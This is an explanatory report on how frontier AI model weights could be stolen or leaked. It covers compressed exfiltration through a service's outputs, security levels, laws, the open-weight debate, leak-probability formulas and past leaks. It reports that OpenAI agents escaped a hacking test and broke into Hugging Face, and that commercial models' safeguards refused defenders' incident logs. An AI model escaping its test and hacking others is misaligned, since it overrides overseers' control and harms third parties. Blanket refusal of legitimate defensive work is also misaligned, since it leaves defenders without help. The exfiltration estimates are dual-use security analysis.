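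The evidence that compression loses little quality comes from a very small model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Compressing it to 1.15 bits per parameter made it about 14 times smaller, rather than 16. After repair, its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. Making it about 28 times smaller lowered the score to 48.4%. Random guessing gets about 25%.

A model with 7 billion parameters did worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 65.5% at only about fivefold compression, although it also received much less repair training. The figure above 100 comes from Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. For that model, the researchers measured how closely the weights matched the originals at 160 times compression, but didn't fully test what the restored model could do. They think larger models may be easier to compress, but nobody can safely assume this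 for a frontier model several hundred times larger than the one that gave the best result.

How long a theft takes depends heavily on what the service sends out. The researchers consider a model with 1.8 trillion parameters that can be compressed to 1/32 of its size. With their highest estimates of what an attacker could smuggle out, a text-only service would leak the uncompressed model in about 16 years and the compressed one in six months. If the service also sends pictures, the theft would take about 118 days without compression and under four days with it.

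They also assume that the defender has a one in a thousand chance of noticing the theft each day. For the text-only service, compression then raises the thief's chance of finishing from about 0.25% to 83%. It matters little for the service with pictures, where the thief would have an 89% chance even without compression. But if the defender's daily chance were 1%, compression would raise the thief's chance against the service with pictures from 31% to 96%. A developer that relies on file size therefore needs to spot a theft within days.

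Brown and colleagues tested ways to protect the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. They also tried altering the weights at intervals without changing how the model behaves, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. An attacker could easily undo this for a single layer, but rebuilding the whole model looked much harder.

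They preferred a watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was running. It costs almost nothing to add and survived ordinary retraining, but they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark can't prevent theft, but it could show a developer which of its cloud partners lost the copy, so it is more useful when a model has several holders.

They also recommend strict limits on uploads, and keeping the language model on different servers from the systems that produce sound and video. An attacker who broke into the language model's server would then have only a small amount of text in which to hide the weights.

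### What developers promise and what the law requires

The leading developers promised much less than SL5 in the safety frameworks they published in 2025. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 security standard with the model Claude Opus 4 in May of that year. The standard aims to stop criminal gangs, terrorists and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or governments that single Anthropic out as a target. This sounds close to SL3. Anthropic also began limiting the traffic that leaves the machines where its weights are stored, so that such a large file would be harder to steal.

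Google DeepMind used RAND's scale in the February 2025 version of its framework. It recommended SL2 for models that could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required stronger security for more capable models but didn't adopt RAND's levels.

A promise doesn't show that the security works, and some outsiders think it doesn't. The journalist Sigal Samuel wrote a Vox article about the leading companies' poor security. Homeland Security Newswire's *OUR PICKS The Biggest AI Companies Seem Terrifyingly Bad at Security* summarises it as claiming that OpenAI and Anthropic are letting American AI secrets slip away.

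American state laws mostly require companies to describe what they do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must cover how they protect the weights of unreleased models, but the law doesn't say how strong the protection must be. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, but the theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A foreign government could therefore steal a company's best model without the company having to report it under that rule.

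New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law requires developers to meet any security level on RAND's scale.

The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and the hardware they run on. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply, and those that sign are asked to name the attackers they intend to stop. These have to include insiders and outside groups that aren't states, so the minimum is roughly the kind of attacker that SL3 addresses. Developers can decide how much to do about foreign governments, as long as regulators accept their protection as adequate.

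Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) think this leaves too much to the companies. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published in the online journal Just Security on 30 November, they argue that the US government must treat the security of frontier AI labs as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. There is a good economic reason to agree. A company that loses its weights loses some of its lead and perhaps some customers, but it doesn't pay for most of the harm the thief then does to others, so it will tend to spend too little on preventing the theft.

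### Can a company reach SL5 and still compete?

The case for security is weaker if no company can adopt the highest level of security and still keep up with its rivals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give plenty of evidence that none can, at least when protecting ideas. The isolated buildings that ISL5 requires can take years to construct and approve. Staff need clearances, and different groups need separate suppliers. The rules allow no exceptions, even when a critical system has broken down. Some ISL4 and ISL5 measures may be impossible without the government's help.

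A leading developer probably couldn't keep up November's pace of releases if its researchers weren't free to travel, work from home or discuss a neighbouring team's ideas. Customers also expect to reach a model online at any time, which limits how far a company can isolate it.

But the harshest of these restrictions come from protecting ideas. Weights are easier to isolate, because most people who use them never need to copy the file. RAND suggests giving these people interfaces that let them work with the model but make the weights hard to copy. A company could protect its weights much more strongly than its ideas and let its researchers work much as they do now. Spies might then learn how the company trains its models, but they would still have to pay for the training.

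A company could also keep its most dangerous model in an isolated data centre for its own research, and sell weaker ones. That would not protect models already on sale through several cloud providers.

The long delays are a reason to start early. A secure data centre that takes three years to build will be too late to protect any model on sale now, but it could protect the models of 2030. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might ever need ISL4 or ISL5 to start planning immediately, even if they don't yet know when they will need it.

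Governments can ease some of the competitive pressure on AI developers. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors, but a rule that applied to every American developer would slow them all. Foreign rivals would still be free to hurry, though they wouldn't need to if they could steal the best American model.

The objection therefore seems right about today's commercial models. Anthropic could not bring Fable up to SL5 in the few months before its next release while selling it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The objection is much less convincing against SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a fairly normal company could probably achieve even ISL3, which covers ideas as well. SL4 for weights looks possible with years of preparation and some loss of convenience.

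Against the most determined states, however, the number of holders still matters. If companies can reach only SL4, each extra holder gives such a state another target. If the government helps some companies reach SL5, it will have to divide a limited supply of cleared guards, shielded buildings and counter-intelligence officers among them. Forethought makes a similar point about the limited attention of the president and other senior officials. A country that wants SL5 protection for its best models may have to choose which few companies can hold them.

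## The case that wide access is safer than secrecy

Supporters of openness want many people to hold powerful models, so that the public has the same tools as criminals, governments and large companies. They mean publishing weights deliberately, but their argument also implies that if a model would have been safe to publish, stealing it mostly hurts the developer's profits.

### Asking what a model adds

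Warnings about open models often describe something harmful that a model can do and stop there. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that this proves little. A language model may give accurate facts about a deadly virus, but so may Wikipedia. The 25 authors, who include staff of Meta and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, want researchers to measure marginal risk instead. Their framework has six steps. Here is how they applied it to AI that searches software for security holes:

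1. Name the threat, including who would attack and with what resources. In this case the attackers range from lone hackers to states.
2. Work out the risk that exists without open models. Hackers already had automatic tools for finding flaws, some of them free. They also need only one flaw, while a defender has to worry about all of them.
3. Look at existing defences. Companies protect their systems in layers, run the same search tools on their own software, and pay outsiders to report bugs.
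4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The researchers knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used one to automate the search. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because a developer can't easily tell a criminal's search from a security engineer's.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the added risk. Language models had already improved one popular bug-finding tool, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
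6. State the assumptions. The researchers assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that better models wouldn't greatly favour attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. Using the same steps, they reached a very different conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier for amateurs to produce, some of the models ran on an iPhone, and good defences were hard to find. When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework, six were incomplete. The dangers those six studies described may be real, but the studies hadn't shown that open models increased them.

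The conclusion about security holes applies to the models of early 2024, and at least one of its assumptions now looks doubtful. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the best commercial models wouldn't help the company's defenders investigate. The framework is still useful because it shows which steps need redoing.

For a leak, the baseline is the best model the thief could have downloaded legally, and in November no such model matched Fable 5.2. This comparison has a weakness, which is that the baseline moves. Suppose each of ten successive open models raises some risk by a tenth compared with the one before. Each increase looks minor, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.6, so someone has to track the total as well as each increase.

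Kapoor and colleagues also leave out AI takeover, which they call speculative, and they admit that the framework can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. A low score would therefore not reassure Yudkowsky.

### Defenders who can't wait for permission

OpenAI models acting as agents broke into Hugging Face after escaping from a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that it lasted four and a half days.

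Hugging Face staff first sent records of the attack to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked them because they were full of real attack commands and malicious code. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Agents built on GLM-5.2 reconstructed the timeline, worked out which passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, none of the exposed passwords had to leave Hugging Face's systems.

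Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, concluded that "secrecy is not the answer", according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. He wants every defender to have more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that his co-founder Thomas Wolf said defenders need such tools within hours or even minutes and can't wait for a company to vet them. David Sacks used the incident to argue about marginal risk, writing that he saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", in a post quoted in ECNS's *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (2026).

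The official disclosure is more cautious than Delangue's position. It advises companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, but adds that this is not an argument against safety measures on commercial services. Hugging Face also benefits when open models succeed. The Next Web quotes Delangue predicting that "probably open models will be kings" in the AI cybersecurity market.

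The episode is good evidence that blanket refusals can hurt defenders, but weaker evidence for publishing the very best models. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the investigation, though it reportedly performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were already a step behind the newest American models. It also helped investigate the break-in rather than prevent it.

Hugging Face could also get help from OpenAI, which put it on a trusted access programme that gives approved defenders more freedom. A company could apply for this before an emergency, just as it could install an open model in advance. Nobody can refuse the company an open model, but it needs the chips to run one. One reader of the disclosure asked what a small business should do if it can't afford a powerful server. Delangue seems to recognise the problem. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in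 wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build defences.

A published model also reaches attackers and defenders on the same day, and attackers may be quicker to benefit. A hacker who finds a flaw can use it immediately, while the defender has to write a fix, test it and persuade everyone to install it. Defenders can search their own software for flaws before anyone attacks it, as supporters of openness point out, but this works much better if they get the model first. A developer can arrange this by giving the model to software companies and hospitals some months before publishing it.

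A leak gives defenders less than publication does. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 openly because Z.ai had released it. If Fable's weights appeared on a file-sharing site, criminals would use them at once, while most companies' lawyers would tell their security teams not to use them. If a government stole the weights and kept quiet, defenders would get nothing.

### What the open letter asks for

Eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, supporters of openness made their case to Washington in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, prompted the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted roughly 25 initial signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI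 signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon but not Anthropic.

The letter asks the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It also requests help for startups and researchers who need computing power, and public investment in shared datasets and testing tools. It defends distillation as a normal technique and asks the government to deal with unlawful copying through narrower rules.

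The letter's safety argument is that closed models can fail too. Thieves can break in, customers can misuse them, and outsiders may not be able to see what has gone wrong. If everybody depends on a few closed models, each one is a single point of failure. With open models, thousands of people can look for flaws and fix them, as they do with open-source software. The letter concedes that a developer loses control of weights once they are public, and that altered versions are hard to trace. It also lists "self-improving models" as something open weights could let companies own, which people worried about self-modification would consider a danger.

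Many signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and many of the others would like to pay less for AI. Google and OpenAI mostly sell closed models, and signing doesn't oblige them to publish anything. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said the world needs both closed and open frontier models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post denying that the company had ever wanted a ban on open weights. He asked for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and for measures to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments and stop industrial-scale distillation. Amodei doubts that defenders will always benefit as much as attackers. He worries most about biology, where a model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defending against it would take years even if everything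 went well.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the debate. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible, but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers from getting advanced AI.

### If only a few hold the strongest models

Some people worry more about a few organizations controlling the most capable AI models than about the models being stolen. A ruler today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do their work, whoever controlled the best models would need far fewer people's consent, and everyone else would find it hard to compete with, monitor or resist them. On this view, having more organizations hold the models is a protection, because no single company or government can then dominate the rest.

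Kapoor and colleagues make a milder form of the argument. The developer of a closed model decides alone what the model will and won't do, which gives it influence like that of social media companies as more people get their information through AI. Open models let other people make different choices. They also reduce the danger of everyone depending on the same system, as much of the world depended on processors with the Spectre and Meltdown flaws.

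The argument assumes that having the weights gives people power, which is only partly true. A company with 100,000 chips can run a thousand times as many copies of a published model as a company with 100, and it can also afford to train the next model. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices, and they accept that openness is unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply chips and computing power. An authoritarian government can also download the weights, and it may have more chips than the people it wants to control.

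It also assumes that the alternative to publication is a handful of holders who answer to nobody. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) suggests other ways to spread control, such as giving outside researchers and auditors special access to closed models and giving the public a say in how companies develop and govern them. These measures might work well against an overbearing company in a healthy democracy, but they would be much less useful against a government trying to seize power, since it would control the auditors.

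Publishing weights and keeping them secret can both be mistakes that are hard to undo. Nobody can recall published weights, and a group that uses AI to make itself impossible to challenge may stay in power for a very long time. So someone who fears tyranny more than a pandemic can reasonably accept more danger from publication than Amodei would.

However, theft is a poor way to spread power. The groups best able to steal a well-guarded model are powerful states, which would probably keep it to themselves. Ordinary people would gain from a public leak only if they had the hardware to run the model.

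### Models too dangerous to publish at first

Seger and colleagues agree that open-source software has done a lot of good, but they don't expect the same of very capable AI. Flaws in a model are slow and expensive to find, and often have no simple fix. The developer can't make anyone switch to a better version, and criminals have good reason to keep the old one. People who download a model can also remove its safeguards or train it to do new harmful things. The researchers conclude that some models will be too risky to publish "at least initially", though they may become safe to publish later, once society is better prepared. In 2023 they thought existing models had arguably not reached the most dangerous level.

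Kapoor and colleagues count Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks among the six incomplete studies. Seger and colleagues can answer that publication is irreversible, so waiting for complete evidence may mean getting it too late. The open letter's signatories, by contrast, want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for such harms is a bad plan for engineered pandemics, though it is tolerable for fake images, since the government can still go after the websites that spread them.

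Many supporters of openness could accept testing before release as a compromise. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* gives the example of OpenAI, which delayed an open-weight model in 2025 because of safety concerns. Seger and colleagues want such tests to cover what a model could do after someone retrains it, as well as how it behaves with its safeguards in place. A thief may take a model before its developer has run any of these tests, so developers would be wise to run them early, even on models they never intend to publish.

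The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes tiered release. Most models could stay open. Above some level of danger, only researchers with checked credentials could download the weights, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated system that doesn't give them the weights. The choice between downloads and sandboxes matters a lot for leaks, because if 50 universities download a model, it has 50 new holders, each with its own students and laptops, while a sandbox adds none.

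Tiers also only work if most of the leading developers take part. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. According to the Centre for Future Generations, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks that July. Those benchmarks don't measure skill with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous. But if R1 was at least as dangerous, people could have got similar help from it despite Anthropic's caution.

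## How the chance of a leak grows with the number of holders

If 50 universities each download a model, and each has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 64%. The figure is below 100% because several universities might leak the model in the same year, and in some years none would. People who want fewer holders and people who want better security could both accept this calculation, but they disagree about its inputs and about whether real holders and thieves behave as simply as it assumes.

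### The basic formula

Call the chance that one holder leaks the model during some period p. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − p. If there are n holders, and a leak at one makes a leak at another no more or less likely, the chance that none of them leaks is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

| Chance that each holder leaks | 1 holder | 3 holders | 6 holders | 12 holders |
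|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 11% | 22% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 47% | 72% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 98% | 99.98% |

An extra holder changes the outcome only if none of the existing n holders leaks and the new one does, so it adds p(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> to the total chance of a leak. When p is 2%, a fourth holder adds 1.9 percentage points, nearly the full 2. When p is 10%, a seventh holder adds 5.3 points and a thirteenth adds 2.8. When p is 50%, a seventh holder adds only 0.8 points, because at least one of the first six has almost certainly leaked the model already.

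Someone who thinks AI companies have terrible security therefore has less reason to worry about a seventh holder than someone who thinks their security is fairly good.

The formula gives only the chance of at least one leak. That is enough if the first leak puts the weights on a public website, since a second would add nothing. But a spy agency that steals a model will probably keep it to itself, so the number of leaks matters too. The average number is n times p, which keeps rising as holders are added. Twelve holders with a 50% chance each would suffer six leaks on average, perhaps to six different groups.

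### Weak holders and shared suppliers

Real holders aren't equally careful. Suppose five each have a 2% chance of leaking and a sixth has a 30% chance. Multiplying their chances of not leaking gives about a 63% chance of no leak, so the risk of at least one leak is about 37%. Removing one of the careful holders lowers this risk to 35%, while removing the careless one lowers it to just under 10%. Bringing the careless one up to the others' standard lowers it to 11%, which is almost as large a reduction without removing anybody.

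Dean (2025) judged that the leading developers' security did differ. His *Security Forecast*, which accompanies AI 2027, a fictional scenario of very fast AI progress, assumes that about 1,000 employees at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could work with the weights at the end of 2024. He thought this kept those companies at the second of the five security levels, and that Google might have been at the third. Anthropic introduced stricter controls the month after he published, so his ranking may be out of date.

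Holders also share suppliers. Dean thought the developers' security probably depended on products such as Nvidia's confidential computing, which is meant to keep data secret while a chip processes it. A flaw in such a product could expose several companies at once.

Suppose six holders each have a 10% chance of leaking, and half of this risk comes from a shared product, which has a 5% chance of failing and exposing all six. If the product doesn't fail, each holder has a 5.3% chance of leaking from causes of its own, which keeps its total at 10%. The chance that nothing leaks is 0.95 × 0.947<sup>6</sup>, or about 69%.

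The chance of at least one leak has therefore fallen from 47% to 31%, although no holder has become safer. The leaks are now more likely to happen together. Six independent holders would all leak in the same period about once in a million periods, but with the shared product all six leak in about 5% of periods.

This is an improvement if all six hold the same model, since six leaks of one model are hardly worse than one. It is much worse if they are rival developers with six different models, because a single flaw could give a thief all six. The improvement also disappears if the shared product adds to the holders' existing risk instead of replacing part of it, because the chance of a leak then rises to about 50%.

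A shared flaw also limits how much cutting the number of holders can reduce the risk of a leak. In the example, a seventh holder would add 3.6 percentage points to the risk, instead of the 5.3 it would add if the holders' risks were independent. But cutting the number to one would still leave a 10% risk, half of it from a supplier that the last holder would still use.

### Thieves who choose, and the time they have

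The formula assumes that each holder faces a separate danger. This is reasonable for accidents and for disgruntled employees, who steal from their own employer. But an outside attacker has limited time and money and can choose which holders to spend them on.

Suppose a gang has 12 months, and each month of work gives it a 4% chance of breaking into whichever company it is attacking. If it spends the whole year on one company, its chance of success is about 39%. The chance is the same if it spends two months on each of six companies, so the five extra holders make no difference.

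The first few weeks of an attack may be the most productive, because the gang starts with the easy tricks, such as trying stolen passwords and looking for servers that nobody has updated. It is then worth trying these on every holder, and each extra holder adds to the risk. Other attacks need months of preparation before they have any chance of working, so the gang would do better to concentrate on the weakest company than to split its effort.

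If an attacker can tell which company is weakest, a seventh holder raises the chance of a leak only if it is weaker than the other six. A typical company has a one in seven chance of being the weakest of seven, and a one in twenty chance of being the weakest of twenty. The chance of a leak therefore still grows with the number of holders, but more and more slowly.

The chance of a leak grows with time in the same way as it grows with the number of holders. If p is 10% a year, six holders that keep a model for one year have a 47% chance of leaking it, and so does one holder that keeps it for six years. The chance depends on the total number of holder-years. A company that shares its model with five partners for six months may therefore take less risk than a company that shares with nobody but leaves old weights on its servers for a decade. Old weights become less dangerous once people can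 legally download something as good, so holder-years don't have to be counted indefinitely.

Deleting copies reduces only the future risk of a leak. If six holders keep a model for two years, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 72%. If four of them delete their copies after the first year, the chance falls to 57%, because any of the six could have leaked the model during that year.

### What p might be

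Nobody has a good estimate of p, and a lot depends on who is trying to steal the model.

In an online discussion, one participant argued that companies will want SL5, the highest security level on RAND's scale, once AI makes AI research ten times faster. He took SL5 to mean that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years. For a company at SL5, p would then be 10 to 20% over two years, or roughly 5 to 11% a year.

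Someone who used to work in formal computer security replied that even this was too optimistic. He first took "top-priority" to mean a priority for the whole Chinese state, on a level with its own survival. After learning that it meant one of the three most important cyberattacks of the year, he still didn't think anyone could expect to protect a file for two years while people were using it. He also thought that RAND had left out many ordinary spying techniques, and that no company would accept the isolation SL5 requires. He preferred to prepare for what happens after a theft. Neither of them had data. Even on the optimist's figures, if six SL5 holders each faced a separate operation of this kind, the chance of at least one theft in two years would be between 47% and 74%. Even the strongest states run only a few such operations, though, so most of the six would probably face something weaker.

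Two people can both say "SL5" and have very different risks in mind, because they may define it differently. Dean counts a company as reaching a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching attacker from stealing the weights in under two months. That percentage is higher than 80 to 90%, but it covers a much shorter period. If the attacker made a fresh attempt every two months, each with an independent 5% chance of success, it would have a 26% chance of succeeding within a year and a 46% chance within two years. The attempts wouldn't be fully independent in practice, since a defence that stops one may well stop the next.

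Forecasts give lower numbers. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, a set of questions on a forecasting website, asked whether anyone would steal or leak the weights of any AI system from a frontier lab before 2030. The estimate from six forecasters was 57%, and the figure on Metaculus was later 68%. If there are six such labs, solving the formula for p gives roughly 3 to 4% per lab per year. That is too high for a lab's best model, because the leak of a small, old model would also count. On the other hand, a theft that nobody discovers wouldn't count.

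An older Metaculus question, *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), had more forecasters. It was about OPT-175B, a language model from Meta. The 57 forecasters gave a median chance of 1% that a leak or hack would make the model's weights public by the start of 2023. No leak or hack did, but that would also have been the most likely result if the true chance had been 10%.

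Security professionals seem more worried about states. Dean reports that in anonymous polls at AI security workshops, they strongly agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. He took this as a sign that current security falls far short of stopping a state.

The formula also applies to people. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the employees with access to an American developer's most valuable secrets are passing them to China, as spies or under pressure. He considers this roughly consistent with the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. If 1,000 employees have access, the chance that at least one is compromised is over 99%. With 200 it is 63%, and with 100 it is 39%.

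A compromised employee may not be able to copy the weights, so these figures are not estimates of p. But they suggest that a company could reduce the risk from spies more by cutting access from 1,000 people to 100 than the industry could by going from three companies to two.

### Secrets that many people know

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to measure how quickly people give away a secret. He wanted to show that hoaxes such as a faked moon landing would soon be exposed, because too many people would have to keep quiet. In his model, each person who knows the secret has a small chance of exposing it each year, on purpose or by accident. He used this to estimate how long the secret is likely to last.

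He estimated that chance from three exposed secrets. For each, he assumed that the probability of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out.

| Secret | People involved, at most | Years until exposure | Chance per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass internet surveillance by America's National Security Agency | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
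| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Even if each member has a 4.1 in a million chance of leaking the secret each year, a group that wants to keep the risk of exposure below 5% can have only about 2,500 members if the secret has to last five years, and 1,257 if it has to last ten.

The paper contained a mathematical mistake. Grimes calculated the risk of exposure up to a given date by multiplying the number of years by the risk per year on that date. This works if the number of people stays the same. But he also applied this method to groups whose members gradually die, and got a chance of exposure that rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell. The chance that a secret has come out by a given date can't fall over time, because an exposed secret can't become secret again.

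In *Correction* (2016), Grimes added up the risk year by year instead, so that the total can only rise. He had written that, for a one-off event whose participants are 40 years old on average, the risk passes 5% with about 650 people. He corrected this to about 1,328 people, with the risk passing 5% within ten years. His results for groups of constant size didn't change. For the same reason that the total can't fall, deleting a copy of a model doesn't remove the chance that it has already leaked.

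Readers had raised broader objections before the correction came out. A commenter in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) argued that removing the faulty part would leave only a standard probability curve, and that the numbers Grimes put into it were "completely unsupportable". Another pointed out that statisticians had been using models with changing risks since 1972.

The model also caps the rate of exposure at one a year, so even a secret with a billion keepers would take three years to reach a 95% chance of coming out. The cap makes almost no difference for groups the size of an AI company.

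In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) applied the corrected version to a growing group. A secret kept by about 53,000 public health workers would have a 95% chance of coming out within 740 weeks. If the researchers publishing on COVID-19 also had to keep the secret, and their number grew as it did in reality, the time would fall to 97 weeks. AI companies that are hiring quickly face the same problem with their research secrets.

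Grimes's lowest figure gives a 0.4% chance of exposure in a year for 1,000 employees at an AI company, and his highest gives about 20%. That range is too wide to be of much use for prediction. Grimes also studied only secrets that came out, which makes people look less discreet than they are. But he counted the whole staff of the National Security Agency, most of whom probably knew nothing about the surveillance, and this makes people look more discreet than they are.

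His three secrets were also scandals, and people exposed at least two of them because they thought the public ought to know. An engineer who knows how an AI model works may feel no duty to reveal it. His model of leaks suits algorithmic insights better than weights, because far more people can repeat an idea than can walk out with two terabytes of data. It also leaves out hackers and other outsiders.

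### When the most optimistic holder decides

Some leaks happen because a well-meaning person thinks that release would be good for the world. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why such leaks become more likely as the number of holders grows, even if every holder means well.

Suppose several people could each release something, and each wants to do so only if it would help. They estimate the benefit in good faith, but some estimates are too high and others too low. If release would in fact do harm, most of them will see this and hold back, but one person who badly overestimates the benefit can still release it for everyone. The more people there are, the higher the most optimistic estimate is likely to be.

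Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. The winner has bid more than anyone else was willing to pay, and so may have paid too much (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

In the paper's model, p is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful release for a good one, and the chance that at least one of n people makes this mistake is again 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If the harm is as large as the typical error in judging it (one standard deviation), p is about 16%. The chance of a mistaken release is then about 50% with four people and 65% with six. If the harm is twice as large, p falls to 2.3%, and the chance that at least one of six people releases it is only 13%. The curse is therefore strongest when the harm is hard to judge. This is worrying for AI because experts who have studied the same models disagree about whether publishing them would be disastrous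 or beneficial.

In the late 1970s, for example, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked it out and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than the bomb's spread would. In 1859, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

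Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that when several people can each act alone, they should make themselves less likely to do so. They could share their evidence first, hold a majority vote, follow an existing law, or demand a larger benefit before acting. Under one set of assumptions, two people should each act only if the benefit looks larger than about half the typical error in their estimates, and four people only if it looks as large as the full error. Letting the tallest person decide would work nearly as well, because the decision would no longer always fall to the most optimistic person.

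A vote among AI developers would leave out any group that thought the technology was too dangerous to build, because that group wouldn't have built it. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem in general terms and consider including people who can't act themselves.

They also admit that past cases may count against their argument. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of his colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They answer that people may remember the successes of independent action better than its failures, and that past societies discouraged such action so strongly that some extra boldness did them good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, emphasizes their concession.

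Whistleblowing about an AI company can be valuable for the same reasons Ellsberg's leak was, but it rarely requires leaking the weights. An employee can tell the public that a model failed its safety tests without giving anyone the model. Mistaken secrecy is also easier to correct than a mistaken release. If five developers wrongly withhold a useful model, a sixth can still publish it the next year.

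The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently, which may exaggerate the danger. Developers who read the same research and hire from the same universities will often make the same mistakes. The calculation also applies only to people who can release the model. A cloud company that hosts someone else's weights would break its contract by releasing them, and probably wouldn't do so to benefit humanity.

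### Fewer holders or safer ones

Twelve holders, each with a 10% chance of leaking, have a 72% chance of a leak between them. Halving the number of holders lowers this to 47%, and halving each holder's risk lowers it to 46%. Halving the risk is always slightly better, because two holders at 5% have a 9.75% chance of a leak between them, compared with 10% for one holder at 10%. The choice should therefore depend mostly on which is cheaper, and on whether the holders' risks are independent.

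Between two and four companies hold the weights of Fable 5.2. If each has a 2% chance of losing them to criminals or a dishonest employee this year, going from four holders to two would cut the chance of a leak from about 8% to 4%. The reduction is worthwhile and requires no new security technology.

Suppose a state is determined to get the model and has an 80% chance of success against each holder it attacks. Going from four holders to two lowers its overall chance from 99.8% to 96%, which is too little to justify much effort. Reducing the number of holders would matter more if better security brought the chance per holder down to 5%, because the same cut would then lower the state's overall chance from 19% to 10%.

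## What has leaked from AI developers so far

Nobody publishes figures on how often AI companies lose control of their models, so any estimate must rely on news reports, court cases and company admissions. Since 2022, model weights from at least three companies have become public without permission. No leading developer has confirmed that an intruder stole its best model. Companies have more often lost code, documents and passwords, or found unauthorized people using a model they were supposed to keep restricted.

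| Date | Owner | What got out | How | Who got it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Google | Files on AI chips and data centres | An employee copied them | The employee, who had ties to Chinese firms |
| October 2022 | NovelAI | Code and weights of image models | Break-in | The public |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Staff discussions of its technology | Break-in to an internal forum | One hacker, as far as anyone knows |
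| March 2023 | Meta | LLaMA weights | Someone posted a download link | The public |
| January 2024 | Mistral | Weights of an older model, "miqu" | A customer's employee uploaded them | The public |
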